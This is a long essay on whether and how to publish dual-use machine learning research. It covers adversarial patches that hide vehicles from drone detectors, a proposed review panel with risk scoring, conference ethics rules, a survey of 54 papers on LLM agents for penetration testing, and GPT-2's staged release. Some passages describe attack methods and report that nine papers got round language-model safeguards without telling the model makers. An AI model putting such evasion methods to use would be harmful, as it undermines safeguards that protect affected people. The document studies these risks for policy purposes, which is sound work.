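Companies can also protect the system around the model, which is cheaper. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before it relies on a model to judge a post's content. Eykholt and colleagues tested a monitor that looks for someone sending many nearly identical images, as an attacker does in trial and error. It caught 87 of 100 query-only attacks on the adversarially trained network. When the attacker inserted 35 rounds of harmless images between attempts, the monitor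 still caught 67, and the attack took far longer.

None of this helps much against a patch on an aircraft, because the first image the enemy's detector receives already contains the finished attack. Eykholt and colleagues accept that the model itself has to be robust in such a case.

Adversarial examples thus have the same main problem as the master keys. A partial defence exists, at least against tiny changes, but each owner has to retrain each model to get it, and the retrained models make more mistakes.

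### Who has used these attacks?

Attackers have gained less from the research than the number of papers would suggest, mostly because they have easier methods. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with an invisible change, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Spammers have disguised their messages for decades. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright software, and their viewers don't mind the altered picture.

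Apruzzese and colleagues looked for the attacks in practice. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then studied phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company's detector had given 9,174 pages an uncertain score in July 2022. The researchers checked about half of these until they had 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector. The changes were crude, such as blurred logos (23 pages), cropping (20) or a company name in a different style (25). The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had computed a gradient, but could not be certain.

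The sample would also have missed any adversarial example that made the detector confident a page was harmless, because it included only pages with an uncertain score. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common and often good enough, but it is weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks. In most of them, researchers had demonstrated an attack or reported a weakness, and there was no sign that a criminal had used it. In two cases, outsiders got past commercial products, a spam filter and an antivirus program, and then disclosed how. The clearest crime was a $77 million fraud against the Chinese tax system. The thieves used photographs of other people and deepfake software to get past a face recognition check, which required no gradients. Raff and colleagues also cite tests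 in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

There is little sign that publishing attacks has caused harm, but the evidence is mostly about companies and stops in 2024. An army that fooled an enemy's drones would have good reason to keep quiet, as would the army whose drones failed. The best-known military case, the tyres Russia put on its bombers, has no obvious connection to the research.

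The same evidence also makes the benefit to defenders look smaller. Few companies have acted on the warning that publication is supposed to give. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Most of the additional people who started working on the problem were academics, and many of them designed further attacks.

The armed forces in the Goldilocks zone would be those with a few capable programmers but no research programme. A state with good AI researchers could have found these methods without help, and the Dutch defence ministry's involvement in the aircraft patches shows that some states do such work themselves. A militia without engineers will use nets and tarpaulins instead. For the forces in between, published code for an aerial patch would save real effort, but it would not supply the knowledge they most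 need, that of the enemy's detector.

### What could a reviewer have known in 2014?

A security reviewer who strictly applied Paul Scharre's test to the first paper by Szegedy and colleagues at the end of 2013, or to the paper on the fast attack a year later, might well have recommended delay. The finding was a candidate for suppression under that test because it had surprised experts and any competent student could reproduce it.

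There were also good reasons to publish the papers. Nobody had yet fooled a camera with a printed object, and the aerial patches were years away. The general idea wasn't new either, since researchers had been studying how to evade spam filters and other learned systems for about a decade. To many readers the result looked like a curiosity. In the blog post *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (Modern Descartes, 2018), an engineer remembers thinking that the famous altered image was "cute" but not useful, because the trick needed exact control of the pixels and access to the network. A reviewer could have guessed that armies would take an interest some day, but nothing in the papers showed when that would happen or whether the trick would work outdoors.

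Even if the reviewer had asked for a delay, coordinated disclosure would not have worked, because the flaw was in every network anyone had tried and there was no single company to warn. The people most likely to find a fix were machine learning researchers in general, who were also the paper's readers.

The best remedy researchers found, adversarial training, came with the fast attack about a year after the first paper. If Szegedy and colleagues had waited a year to publish, they would have had only that partial defence to offer, and there is still no complete fix. Meanwhile, engineers would have put neural networks into cars and weapons without knowing about the weakness. A long delay probably wouldn't have kept the weakness secret anyway, because developers compute gradients whenever they train a network, and sooner or later someone else would have computed them with respect to the image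 instead of the weights.

The code that Du and colleagues released with their aerial patches is a harder case. The military use was plain by then, and the middle group of armed forces benefits most from code. But patches that hid people from cameras were already public, the detector was old, and the results outdoors were uneven. Defenders could also use the code to test their own detectors. Releasing it seems defensible, but a reviewer could reasonably have asked the team to publish the measurements and share the code only on request.

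Reviewers who judge papers one at a time can also miss how small steps add up. Each paper between the first altered photographs and the patches on cars made a modest advance, and a reviewer could have approved every one of them for that reason. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that reviewers may need to judge a whole strand of research. For adversarial examples, the time to do that would have been around 2017, when the attacks first worked on real objects, but by then the underlying method had been public for more than three years.

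### When the attacker has a good cause

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that people who attack an AI system are often protecting themselves or others from harm by those who use it. A face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Photographers at protests could slightly alter their pictures before posting them, so that the police can't automatically identify the people in them. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, also lists preventing unauthorised face recognition and protecting models from being copied among the beneficial uses of adversarial techniques.

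If such uses count as good, then publishing a defence can do harm. Albert and colleagues imagine a state that uses face recognition against peaceful protesters. The protesters cover their faces, and the state adopts published methods for recognising covered faces. They try specially patterned clothes and then glasses, and the state improves its software again. Eventually it identifies them by their irises or the way they walk, which is more invasive than the system they set out to avoid. Albert and colleagues say the scenario is speculative, but its defensive methods came from real papers and a toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu.

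The attacks may not give much protection. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed sticker that people can wear on a hat to defeat face recognition. It worked much less well on other recognition models, and anyone wearing it is obviously trying to hide, which may attract a human guard's attention. Altering photographs before posting them avoids the second problem.

Restricting publication would probably hurt protesters more than the governments watching them. A government can hire researchers or buy from companies that employ them, whereas protesters, who can use a published attack but not develop one, depend on public papers and free software. If a reviewer withheld the code for an attack on face recognition out of concern for security, protesters would be the first to lose it.

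Armed forces raise the same problem. Soldiers can use the same printed pattern to hide a vehicle from a drone whether they are preparing an attack or trying to survive one. A reviewer can estimate how well the pattern works, but whether its use counts as harm depends on which army is using it, and reviewers from different countries will disagree about that.

### What the case supports

On the available evidence, researchers were right to publish the basic work on adversarial examples. The known harm is small, there was no fix to wait for, and published attacks kept developers from trusting defences that didn't work. The case for publishing is weaker than it is for software flaws, though, because publishing a software flaw can lead to a patch, while more than ten years of open research haven't produced a fix for adversarial examples.

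A reviewer of future work in this area could reasonably let general methods through and concentrate on releases that are nearly ready to use. For example, a pattern that anyone can print, published with field tests against a detector that a particular army is known to have bought, would give attackers the knowledge of the target that they now lack. Researchers could also warn the detector's owner before publishing, which would make coordinated disclosure possible. The balance may be different for published attacks on language models, because the company that runs a model can often change its safeguards for all its users at once.

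It is still unknown whether any armed force has used a published attack in combat, and a single confirmed case could change the assessment. It is also unclear how far the result applies to other research. Adversarial examples did little recorded harm partly because attackers already had easy alternatives, such as blurred logos and car tyres. A paper describing an equally harmful method with no easy alternative could favour attackers much more, even if the method were no easier to copy.

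## How would a review system for machine learning papers work?

Nobody seems to have published a complete design for such a review, but since 2018 several groups have proposed parts of one that fit together in sequence. The authors declare what could go wrong, and someone sorts the submissions. A panel studies the few that look dangerous and decides in what form the authors should release them. The authors can appeal, and the panel later revisits its decision. The proposals disagree mainly about who should run the system and whether anyone should have the power to stop a paper.

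Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, offer the fullest plan for reviewing military uses of research. They argue that ethics statements change little because nobody has the authority to act on them. They want universities and funders to set up committees that can veto a use of research when there is a credible risk that the research will be turned into a weapon. The veto would cover transfer and deployment, such as licensing a tracking program to an arms company, but not publication. Yet their sample grant condition also requires a committee to review research on autonomous systems before publication, and it is unclear what the committee could do about a paper it objected to.

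In a hypothetical example, four university researchers have designed a printed sheet for the roof of a truck to hide it from object detectors. They filmed the truck from a drone 80 metres up, and a widely used public detector missed it in seven frames out of ten. They have a paper, a program that generates a new pattern for any detector whose weights the user has, and a set of patterns ready to print. The conference deadline is in ten weeks, and they want to put everything online that day. Their university runs the review because it can act before the preprint appears.

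### What the authors declare

The review starts with the authors, who know the work best. Hecht and colleagues wanted authors to support what they write about harms as carefully as the rest of the paper, with references to research and reputable journalism. As a rough test, they suggested that authors cover any relevant harm that has had significant press coverage. Drone warfare has had plenty, so the patch group would have to discuss it. Hecht and colleagues expected some authors to paste in stock paragraphs, but thought even those would be better than nothing.

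Sahoo and colleagues propose a form for conference submissions on which authors would list the military uses they can foresee, the circumstances in which they would object to deployment, and the conditions of use they recommend. Partnership on AI has drafted questions on its website that cover the threat in more detail. They include who might want to misuse the work, whether those people have the money, skill and data to do so, how soon another group would make the same discovery, and what would have led the authors to regret publishing within a year, if they came to regret it.

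General answers to such questions are of little use, because every paper on hiding from cameras could carry the same warning about criminals and armies. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) therefore asks authors to focus on what their own work adds to existing capabilities and to cite earlier papers for the rest. It also asks them to report the computing power they used, which gives a reviewer some idea of what it would cost an attacker to repeat the work. The patch group would write that earlier patches worked poorly outdoors, that theirs works from 80 metres, and that a new pattern takes two days to produce on one graphics card.

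*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which measures how easily people can influence which sources AI search engines cite, contains a declaration of roughly this kind. It concedes that manipulators could reuse its methods, but gives three reasons to publish: companies already sell such manipulation, defenders need the measurements more than attackers do, and without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The paper releases the results but withholds the templates for generating content, a sensible division that the patch group could copy. But all three reasons favour publication, as one would expect when researchers assess their own work.

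Partnership on AI anticipated this problem and warned against judging a paper's danger only by the risks its authors admit to. If papers are blocked because their authors were frank about risks, later authors will disclose less. Partnership on AI recommends that ordinary peer reviewers assess how thoroughly authors have considered the consequences, and that a different group decide whether the work is too dangerous to release as it stands. It also notes that a good list of possible misuses could guide attackers, so authors might have to submit part of the declaration in confidence. Most authors could finish the form in an hour or two, but the patch group might need a few days.

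### Which papers go to the panel?

Most machine learning papers have no significant military use, so a review system needs a quick way to clear them. Partnership on AI suggests sorting research into risk levels, as biologists do with laboratory work, and lists six factors that might put a paper in a higher level. They include making an activity vastly easier to scale up, imitating humans, and a "significant advance in a contentious domain". None of the six mentions weapons, but the patch would probably count as an advance in a contentious domain.

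Under the sample rule from Sahoo and colleagues, a committee could veto research that applies directly to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, if one of three further conditions holds: a defence agency paid for the work, a defence organisation has approached the researcher about using it, or the publication explicitly discusses weapons. The rule wouldn't cover the patch, which hides trucks from a detector but isn't part of any weapon. The last condition also gives authors a reason to leave weapons out of the paper, which defeats the purpose of the disclosure form. A sorting rule for military risk should depend on what the release lets a reader do, such as find, hit or hide a military target, rather than on what the authors say about it.

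Another way to sort papers is to score them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) describes a list of specific risks, each with a fixed weight for how bad it would be. Each reviewer rates the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results, and the editors average the reviewers' totals. Suppose a reviewer of the patch paper considers two risks:

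- hiding military vehicles: weight 8 × likelihood 3 = 24
- dodging traffic cameras: weight 2 × likelihood 4 = 8

The total is 32. If two other reviewers arrive at 20 and 26, the average is 26. If the average is above a threshold the venue set in advance, the Montreal institute would let the venue reject the paper immediately, have outside experts discuss it, or publish it under stricter requirements.

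Rejecting a paper on this score alone would be a mistake. The method adds up risks, so a paper with twelve trivial ones (weight 2 × likelihood 2 = 4 each) would score 48 and look worse than the patch. It also leaves out any good the paper might do for defenders. But the method could be used to choose which papers deserve a closer look. A trained research officer and two or three academics could sort papers within a week, using the declaration and a draft of each paper. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute concedes that the method will sometimes pass a risky paper, and suggests that publishers track false alarms and adjust the process as they learn.

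### Who sits on the panel?

Partnership on AI recommends that a separate panel of experts from several disciplines assess the papers that reviewers flag, if those papers are otherwise good enough to accept. Sahoo and colleagues describe a sample university committee of three faculty researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative can open a case. The committee has 30 days, a veto takes five of the eight votes, and the members publish their reasons.

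That committee could struggle to assess the patch. A computer vision researcher could tell whether the field test was sound, but the danger depends on what kinds of detector armies use and whether a person checks the output. Partnership on AI suggests on its website that a central organisation keep a pool of advisers, bound by confidentiality agreements, and pick a few for each case. The pool might include computer security specialists, risk analysts, people from affected communities and science fiction writers. A defence official would know more about military detectors than any of them, but the official's employer would have an interest in the outcome.

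Sahoo and colleagues argue strongly that the community seats should give binding votes to people who suffer from military AI, because those people know how armies use the systems and currently have no say. They are fairly easy to identify for a targeting system, but harder for the patch. They could be villagers who live under armed drones and want to hide their trucks, or villagers in the next valley whom a militia could attack with hidden trucks. Both groups have a good claim to a seat, and they would vote in opposite ways.

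In March 2019, Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which AI researchers tried out reviewing research before publication. According to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough, including the paper, code, training data and trained model. The breakthroughs were in generating video, finding software flaws automatically, and conversation and reading comprehension. The players asked how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, and what the world would lose if publication were delayed.

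They also concluded that refusing to publish might only delay the result by months or a few years, until another laboratory published something similar. A panel therefore needs to know how anyone would use the extra time. A three-month delay is useful if the detector's developers could retrain it in that time, but if nobody can do anything, the delay only postpones the harm.

In a survey of 20 AI researchers after the dinner, some thought openness was best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and some wanted to share work within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricts publication at all, everyone should follow the same standards. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific, and people who accept an invitation to such a dinner are probably more interested in review than most researchers.

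### Scoring the patch paper

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) lists five things to consider about dangerous research: how much harm it could do, how soon, how hard it is to get, how much skill it takes to acquire, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. These are good topics for discussion, but a panel can't simply count the "high" ratings, because in Hagendorff's table high harm makes a paper more worrying, while a high skill requirement makes it less so.

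For a single number, a panel could take the Montreal method's severity and likelihood and subtract the benefit to defenders:

$$\text{score} = S \times L - B$$

Severity $S$ is how bad a realistic misuse would be, from 0 to 10. Likelihood $L$ is the probability that someone who could not have carried out that misuse without the release does so within two years. Benefit $B$ is how much harm the release is expected to prevent in the same two years, on the same scale as $S$. A lower score is better, and withholding something scores zero. A positive score means the release is expected to do more harm than good to security. The formula leaves out scientific value, which the panel would have to weigh separately.

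The panel should score each artefact separately, because the group can release one without the others. It might settle on these figures for the patch, all of them invented:

| Release | Severity | Likelihood | Benefit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with results but no exact settings | 6 | 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Code, open to everyone | 6 | 0.20 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Code, for vetted users only | 6 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
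| Patterns ready to print | 6 | 0.25 | 0.2 | +1.3 |

The paper has the largest benefit because its warning is useful even to defenders who can't repair their detectors. *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that systems are most likely to withstand attack if their designers build in backup components and chances for a person to intervene. An army that reads that its detector may miss trucks can add a second sensor or an analyst, even without the code. The code helps developers test and retrain their own models, while the printed patterns help almost no defenders.

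On these figures, the panel would let the group publish the paper, share the code with vetted users and keep the patterns back.

The 0.20 likelihood for the open code depends on the assumption that a pattern designed on a public detector often works on an enemy's, whose weights the attacker doesn't have. If patterns hardly ever carry over, the likelihood might fall to 0.05. The benefit would stay the same, because developers who test their own detectors have the weights. The new score would be 6 × 0.05 − 0.8 = −0.5, which is better than withholding the code or restricting it to vetted users, who would include only some of the people able to use it for defence. The panel should then let the group release the code to everyone. The printed patterns would still score slightly above zero.

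Before voting, the panel could ask the group to check this assumption by running the patterns on three or four other detectors. This would take days and would be more useful than another meeting.

Microsoft developed an older scoring method for computer security called DREAD. According to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), an assessor rates five things out of 10: the damage an attack does, how easy it is to reproduce, how easy it is to carry out, how many users it affects, and how easy the weakness is to discover. The score is the average of the five ratings, so if the patch gets 6, 8, 7, 3 and 4, its score is 28/5 = 5.6.

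DREAD is a poor guide to whether a paper should be published because its last factor is how easy a weakness is to discover. If the weakness becomes common knowledge and its rating for discovery rises from 4 to 9, the DREAD score goes up to 6.6. That makes sense for a company deciding which flaw to fix first, but a panel would achieve less by holding back the patch paper, since attackers would already know about the weakness. Paul Scharre's test does the opposite and targets findings that are hard to discover.

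### Is the score too precise?

One objection is that these numbers are guesses, and that doing arithmetic with them makes them look like measurements. DREAD's history supports this objection. The 2024 paper reports that DREAD has lost ground to more structured methods, partly because its categories are so subjective that different assessors score the same flaw differently.

For the patch, the score for the open code changes sign at a likelihood of 0.8/6, or about 13%, and nobody can reliably distinguish a 10% chance from a 20% chance in a case like this. If three reviewers put the likelihood at 5%, 20% and 40%, their scores are −0.5, +0.4 and +1.6. The average of +0.5 doesn't show that one of them would release the code. Severity is no easier to estimate. A reviewer who expects the patch mostly to protect drivers from drones might give it a 2 instead of a 6, which would make the open code's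 score −0.4, even if that reviewer agrees with the others on every fact.

Multiplying severity by likelihood makes sense only if a severity score of 6 means twice as bad as a 3, and reviewers don't usually choose scores that way. A scale that stops at 10 also can't represent a disaster a thousand times worse than the patch, so a panel would need a separate rule for research that could kill very large numbers of people.

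A panel has to guess how likely misuse is even if it refuses to write down numbers, and scoring lets others see the guess. Hecht and colleagues answered a similar complaint about predicting harms by pointing out that researchers already make uncertain predictions whenever they claim that their work will benefit society. In the patch case, the scores show that the panel disagrees about whether patterns carry over between detectors, which an experiment can settle, and about whether hiding a truck counts as harm, which the members have to settle by argument.

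This is a good reason to use a score in discussion but not to let it decide the outcome. Reviewers should give ranges, keep their individual scores on record, and say which assumption would change their minds. A fixed threshold that automatically rejects papers, which the Montreal institute allows as one option, would rely too heavily on the scores. A low score can also mislead. Partnership on AI warns that a review may create a false sense of security if people believe it has found every risk, and an official score of −0.6 can add to this by making a paper look very safe.

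### What can the panel decide?

Hagendorff ranks what researchers can release in eight grades, from an idea to a finished product. The grades between include, in rising order, pseudocode (an outline of a program that a computer can't run), a detailed paper, data and trained models, and source code. Patterns that are ready to print rank near the top, since a user needs only a large printer. A panel can restrict release at any grade and control when researchers release the work and to whom.

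**Delay.** Partnership on AI's website describes several options: the group could wait until a defence is ready, until a date it announces in advance, or until some event, such as news that another group is about to publish. Announcing a date stops the authors from repeatedly postponing. A six-month delay would give the public detector's developers time to retrain it. It would do less for armies that use other detectors, unless someone warned them, and a rival group might publish first and take the credit. To protect the authors, Partnership on AI suggests that they publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but it can later prove that the authors had the paper on that date. They could also keep a log of accepted but delayed papers to show to employers.

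**Removing details.** The paper could report how often the detector failed but leave out the settings that produced the pattern. Hagendorff cites the precedent of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players. Its developers released only pseudocode, to avoid harming the poker community and online poker companies. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* points out that few groups always publish everything needed to run their systems, so leaving out details is a smaller break with normal practice than it may seem. It stops people who can only copy, but a good programmer could probably work out the missing settings from the paper and earlier research. It also makes it harder for honest researchers to check the results.

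In a staged release, the group could publish the measurements now and the code in six months if there is no sign of misuse. This works best when misuse is visible, as with a flood of fake reviews on a shopping site. An army that used the code to hide its trucks would keep that secret, so six months without reported misuse would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

The group could use **managed access**, sharing the code only with people it has vetted. But a university has few ways to check whether an applicant's employer works for a hostile army, and a single careless user can leak the code. A stricter version, which Hagendorff takes from Brundage and colleagues, keeps the code on the group's own server. A developer could upload a detector and learn how often the patches fool it without seeing the patches themselves. Developers willing to upload their models would keep most of the benefit,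 but armies probably wouldn't upload theirs.

**Conditions of use.** Sahoo and colleagues would let authors attach conditions to a paper, such as a ban on using it in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sites that host code would record those conditions in machine-readable form. A large company with lawyers might comply, but an army at war or a militia would not, so conditions do almost nothing against the people the patch panel is worried about. They are more useful against a respectable supplier that wants to avoid breaking a contract.

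**Withholding everything** prevents the most misuse, at least until someone else makes the same discovery, but it also deprives defenders of the warning. Hagendorff includes "no publication" among the possible results of a review, and the Montreal institute would allow rejection, but Hecht and colleagues would allow neither. Reviewers would have little reason to withhold the written results of the patch paper. Whichever of their suggested likelihoods for the code they use, the results score well below zero once they reduce that likelihood for a reader who has no code.

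### Appeal and re-examination

If the patch group thinks the panel got it wrong, the sample rules of Sahoo and colleagues would let it appeal to a university board that includes outside experts and community representatives. The board could reverse the decision if it found an error of procedure or fact. The patch group's best argument would probably be that the restriction is out of proportion to the risk. Sahoo and colleagues also mention appeals on that ground, but their sample rules don't let the board reverse a decision for that reason.

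Reviews also need to be quick. If the declaration takes a few days, the sorting a week and the panel 30 days, the group has about four weeks left before its deadline. The sample rules set no time limit for the appeals board, so a slow appeal could run past that deadline. A fixed limit of two weeks would prevent this. Sahoo and colleagues expect a review to take 30 to 60 days and call this modest for projects that last years, but the delay would be harder on authors who finish a paper just before it is due.

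The Montreal institute proposes a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection, so that outsiders can check for bias. For security reviews, the list would have to be vague, because disclosing that a roof patch defeats a particular detector would reveal the paper's most important result. The panel could publish the type of research, the decision and the vote, and let the appeals board see the rest.

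Sahoo and colleagues would have the committee re-examine every veto after a year. Some events should lead to an earlier review. If another group releases equivalent code, the patch group's restriction no longer protects anyone, and the panel should lift it. If a defence appears, the code becomes more useful for testing that defence and less useful for attack. The panel should also be ready to tighten a decision, for example if the group learns that an army has bought the detector it tested. The panel could then close the code to new users.

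### Who should run the review?

The steps could take place at seven kinds of institution, which differ mainly in when they can act and what they control.

| Institution | When it can act | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Before the work starts | Money and its conditions | Nobody knows the results yet |
| University | Before the preprint | Its staff and its licences | Few security experts |
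| Company | Before the preprint | Its staff, code and models | Commercial motives |
| Preprint server | On the day of posting | One archive | Authors can post elsewhere |
| Conference | After submission | Acceptance and prestige | The paper may already be public |
| Journal | After submission | Revisions and publication | Most of the field prefers conferences |
| Government office | Whenever authors consult it or the law requires it | Secret knowledge of threats | Its reach ends at the border |

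Funders have the most freedom to reject a project. Even Hecht and colleagues want reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals likely to do net harm, arguing that taxpayers needn't pay for research that hurts them. Many players at the 2019 dinner thought changing a project at the design stage was easier than suppressing its results. But the patch project might have been proposed as a test of how reliable aerial detectors are, and a sensible funder would have approved it.

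Companies can enforce a publication decision better than anyone else, because they own the code and employ the authors. But Partnership on AI lists motives that could distort a company's reviews. The company may publish risky work to attract users to its software, or keep harmless work secret and call that responsible. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening.

Preprint servers are the weak point of any review system run by conferences or journals. Hagendorff reports that mathematicians who were asked what they would do with a dangerous algorithm, such as one that breaks common encryption, typically answered, "I would publish it on arXiv immediately." A server could refuse the patch paper, but its authors could post it on their own website within minutes. Journals have more time than conferences and could demand a delay or a staged release, as Hagendorff suggests. But he also cites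 polls in which most researchers opposed letting editors reject a paper over reviewers' doubts that its findings were socially acceptable.

A government office could do the reviewing. Partnership on AI points to the American board that advises on dangerous biology research, and suggests that AI researchers consider whether they need something similar. Such an office might know which armies use the detector in the patch study, and could tell the university without telling the authors. Other countries would need their own offices.

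The university therefore looks like the best place for the patch review, though it would need outside advisers. It also has a reason to be lenient, since it earns money from licences and reputation from papers. Sahoo and colleagues want funders to counter this by making grants depend on a working committee. They argue for binding powers with a simple mathematical model in which responsibility is lost as it passes along a chain of institutions. With six institutions, only about 13% of it remains enforceable, compared with 100% if the committee has a veto. But they assumed the 100%, so the model isn't evidence that a real committee would use its veto or that anyone would obey it.

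A paper's code needs a second check wherever the paper is reviewed, because the code is usually posted on a public hosting site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Sahoo and colleagues propose that these sites offer different levels of access, ask users what they intend to do, and remove files when users break the conditions. They admit that users can lie and that anyone who has downloaded a file can post it somewhere else.

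These institutions also have to accept one another's decisions. Partnership on AI imagines a team that decides it would be irresponsible to release its training data, and then the conference rejects its paper because all data must be public. The patch group could easily have the same problem with its code. The conference could avoid this by accepting a certificate from the university in place of a public release and letting one or two of its reviewers run the code in confidence.

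## What have conferences and companies tried so far?

No conference or company seems to have run a full review like the one sketched for the truck patch, but several have tried parts of it. Conferences have mostly asked authors to write about possible harm. Companies, which own their researchers' work, have more often delayed or withheld it, though not always for security reasons.

### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

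In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring papers to include a broader impact statement covering their ethical aspects and possible effects on society. It also set up an ethics review by people chosen to judge harms rather than scientific quality. Ordinary reviewers could flag any paper that worried them, but the ethics reviewers read only flagged papers that were otherwise good enough to accept. The organisers reported sending 13 of that year's 9,467 submissions to ethics review and rejecting four of them on ethical grounds.

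The four rejections don't mean that the other papers were harmless, because a paper reached the ethics reviewers only if a machine learning reviewer noticed a problem first. An expert in image recognition may know nothing about how armies use it.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of the impact statements NeurIPS required in 2020. The statements covered topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some were much more specific than others. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs clear guidance and the right incentives. The incentive in 2020 was weak because NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper solely over its impact statement.

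NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and introduced a checklist, which authors submit with their paper. They answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. By 2025 the checklist included a question on whether the paper described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. The guidance suggests conditions of use, restricted access or safety filters. Authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason.

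This question is the closest NeurIPS comes to a publication-stage review. It covers data and models, but the riskiest things the truck patch group wants to release are a program and a set of printable patterns, so the group could answer "not applicable" in good faith.

In its code of ethics, the conference tells authors to consider whether others could use their work to injure or kill people, and it refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Few authors would describe their goal that way. The rule would not stop a paper on tracking people from drones, which its authors can present as a paper on tracking, or the patch paper, which is about hiding trucks.

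The NeurIPS *2026 Conference* (2026) site still links to the 2023 edition of that code. The rule that alarmed authors in 2026 concerned sanctions on their institutions, not the content of their papers.

### What do security conferences require?

Computer security researchers have had to think about misuse for longer, and their conferences have stricter rules. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compared the 2026 rules of six of these conferences. All six reserve the right to reject a paper that handles ethics badly, but they differ in what they ask authors to write. In the table, "conditional" means that a conference only encourages an item or requires it only in some circumstances.

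| Conference | Separate ethics section | Steps to reduce harm | Misuse by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Conditional | No rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule |

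USENIX Security has the most demanding ethics requirements. Authors must identify everyone the work affects, weigh the harms against the benefits and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the harms, or list any they did not reduce. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS cover ethics in a sentence or two.

Several of these conferences also expect coordinated disclosure from authors who find a flaw in someone's product. This is a security check, but it covers only flaws in particular products, and a new method of attack may not involve such a flaw. None of the requirements Happe and Cito list concerns military use. So neither NeurIPS nor any of the six conferences systematically assesses military risk, and even the security conferences require a discussion of misuse only under certain conditions, if at all.

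### 54 papers on AI agents that attack computers

Happe and Cito also checked what authors write when the danger is obvious, in papers that present a working agent for penetration testing. Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A language model in the agent chooses and carries out the steps of the attack. Anyone who obtains such an agent can use it to attack a system whose owner hasn't agreed, and the agent improves whenever its developer swaps in a better model.

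The researchers searched a database of scholarly literature and then followed citations of two early papers, which added preprints the database had missed. This gave them 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. They scored each paper on eleven points, using a codebook based on the conference rules and the Menlo Report, an American guide to ethics in computer research. Happe coded all the papers and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers again from the same codebook, and the two researchers settled every disagreement.

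A paper counted as recognising dual use if it mentioned that someone could misuse the agent. By that standard 31 papers (57%) did, and 19 of those gave a concrete example. To count as reporting a concrete countermeasure, a paper had to do at least one of the following:

- report a newly found vulnerability to the maker of the software
- tell a model's developer how the researchers had got round its safeguards
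- withhold or restrict the code, and give security as the reason
- advise defenders on dealing with AI attackers in particular

Only eight papers (15%) did any of these. Including general advice, such as telling companies to harden their systems, raises the share to about a third.

The result depends a good deal on what counts as a precaution. Happe and Cito also made the most generous assumption they could, that every author who didn't mention releasing code had withheld it to prevent misuse. On that assumption, and counting general advice as a precaution, 38 of the 54 papers (70%) took at least one. Happe and Cito could only measure what authors wrote down, so the true share of careful authors probably lies between 15% and 70%.

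Ninety-one percent of the papers described how they protected their own experiments, for instance by running the agent on an isolated network. Nine papers reported getting round a language model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the company that made the model.

Twenty-one papers published their code, and another six printed the instructions given to the model. Of these 27 papers, 70% acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the rest. Writing about misuse didn't stop researchers from releasing an agent. Perhaps publishing the code made them feel they should warn readers.

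Peer review made no visible difference either. Discussion of ethics was about one and a half times as common in the preprints as in the peer-reviewed papers, although the sample is too small to rule out chance. Most of the papers predate the conferences' stricter 2026 rules, which could still have an effect. Happe and Cito doubt they will, because authors can satisfy most of the new rules by describing harms without preventing any.

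### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could write a coherent nine-paragraph news article from two sentences about unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger versions, the training code, and key parts of the dataset.

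| Date in 2019 | Largest version open to everyone (number of weights) |
|---|---|
| February | 117 million |
| May | 345 million |
| August | 762 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

(OpenAI later corrected the three smaller figures slightly upwards.)

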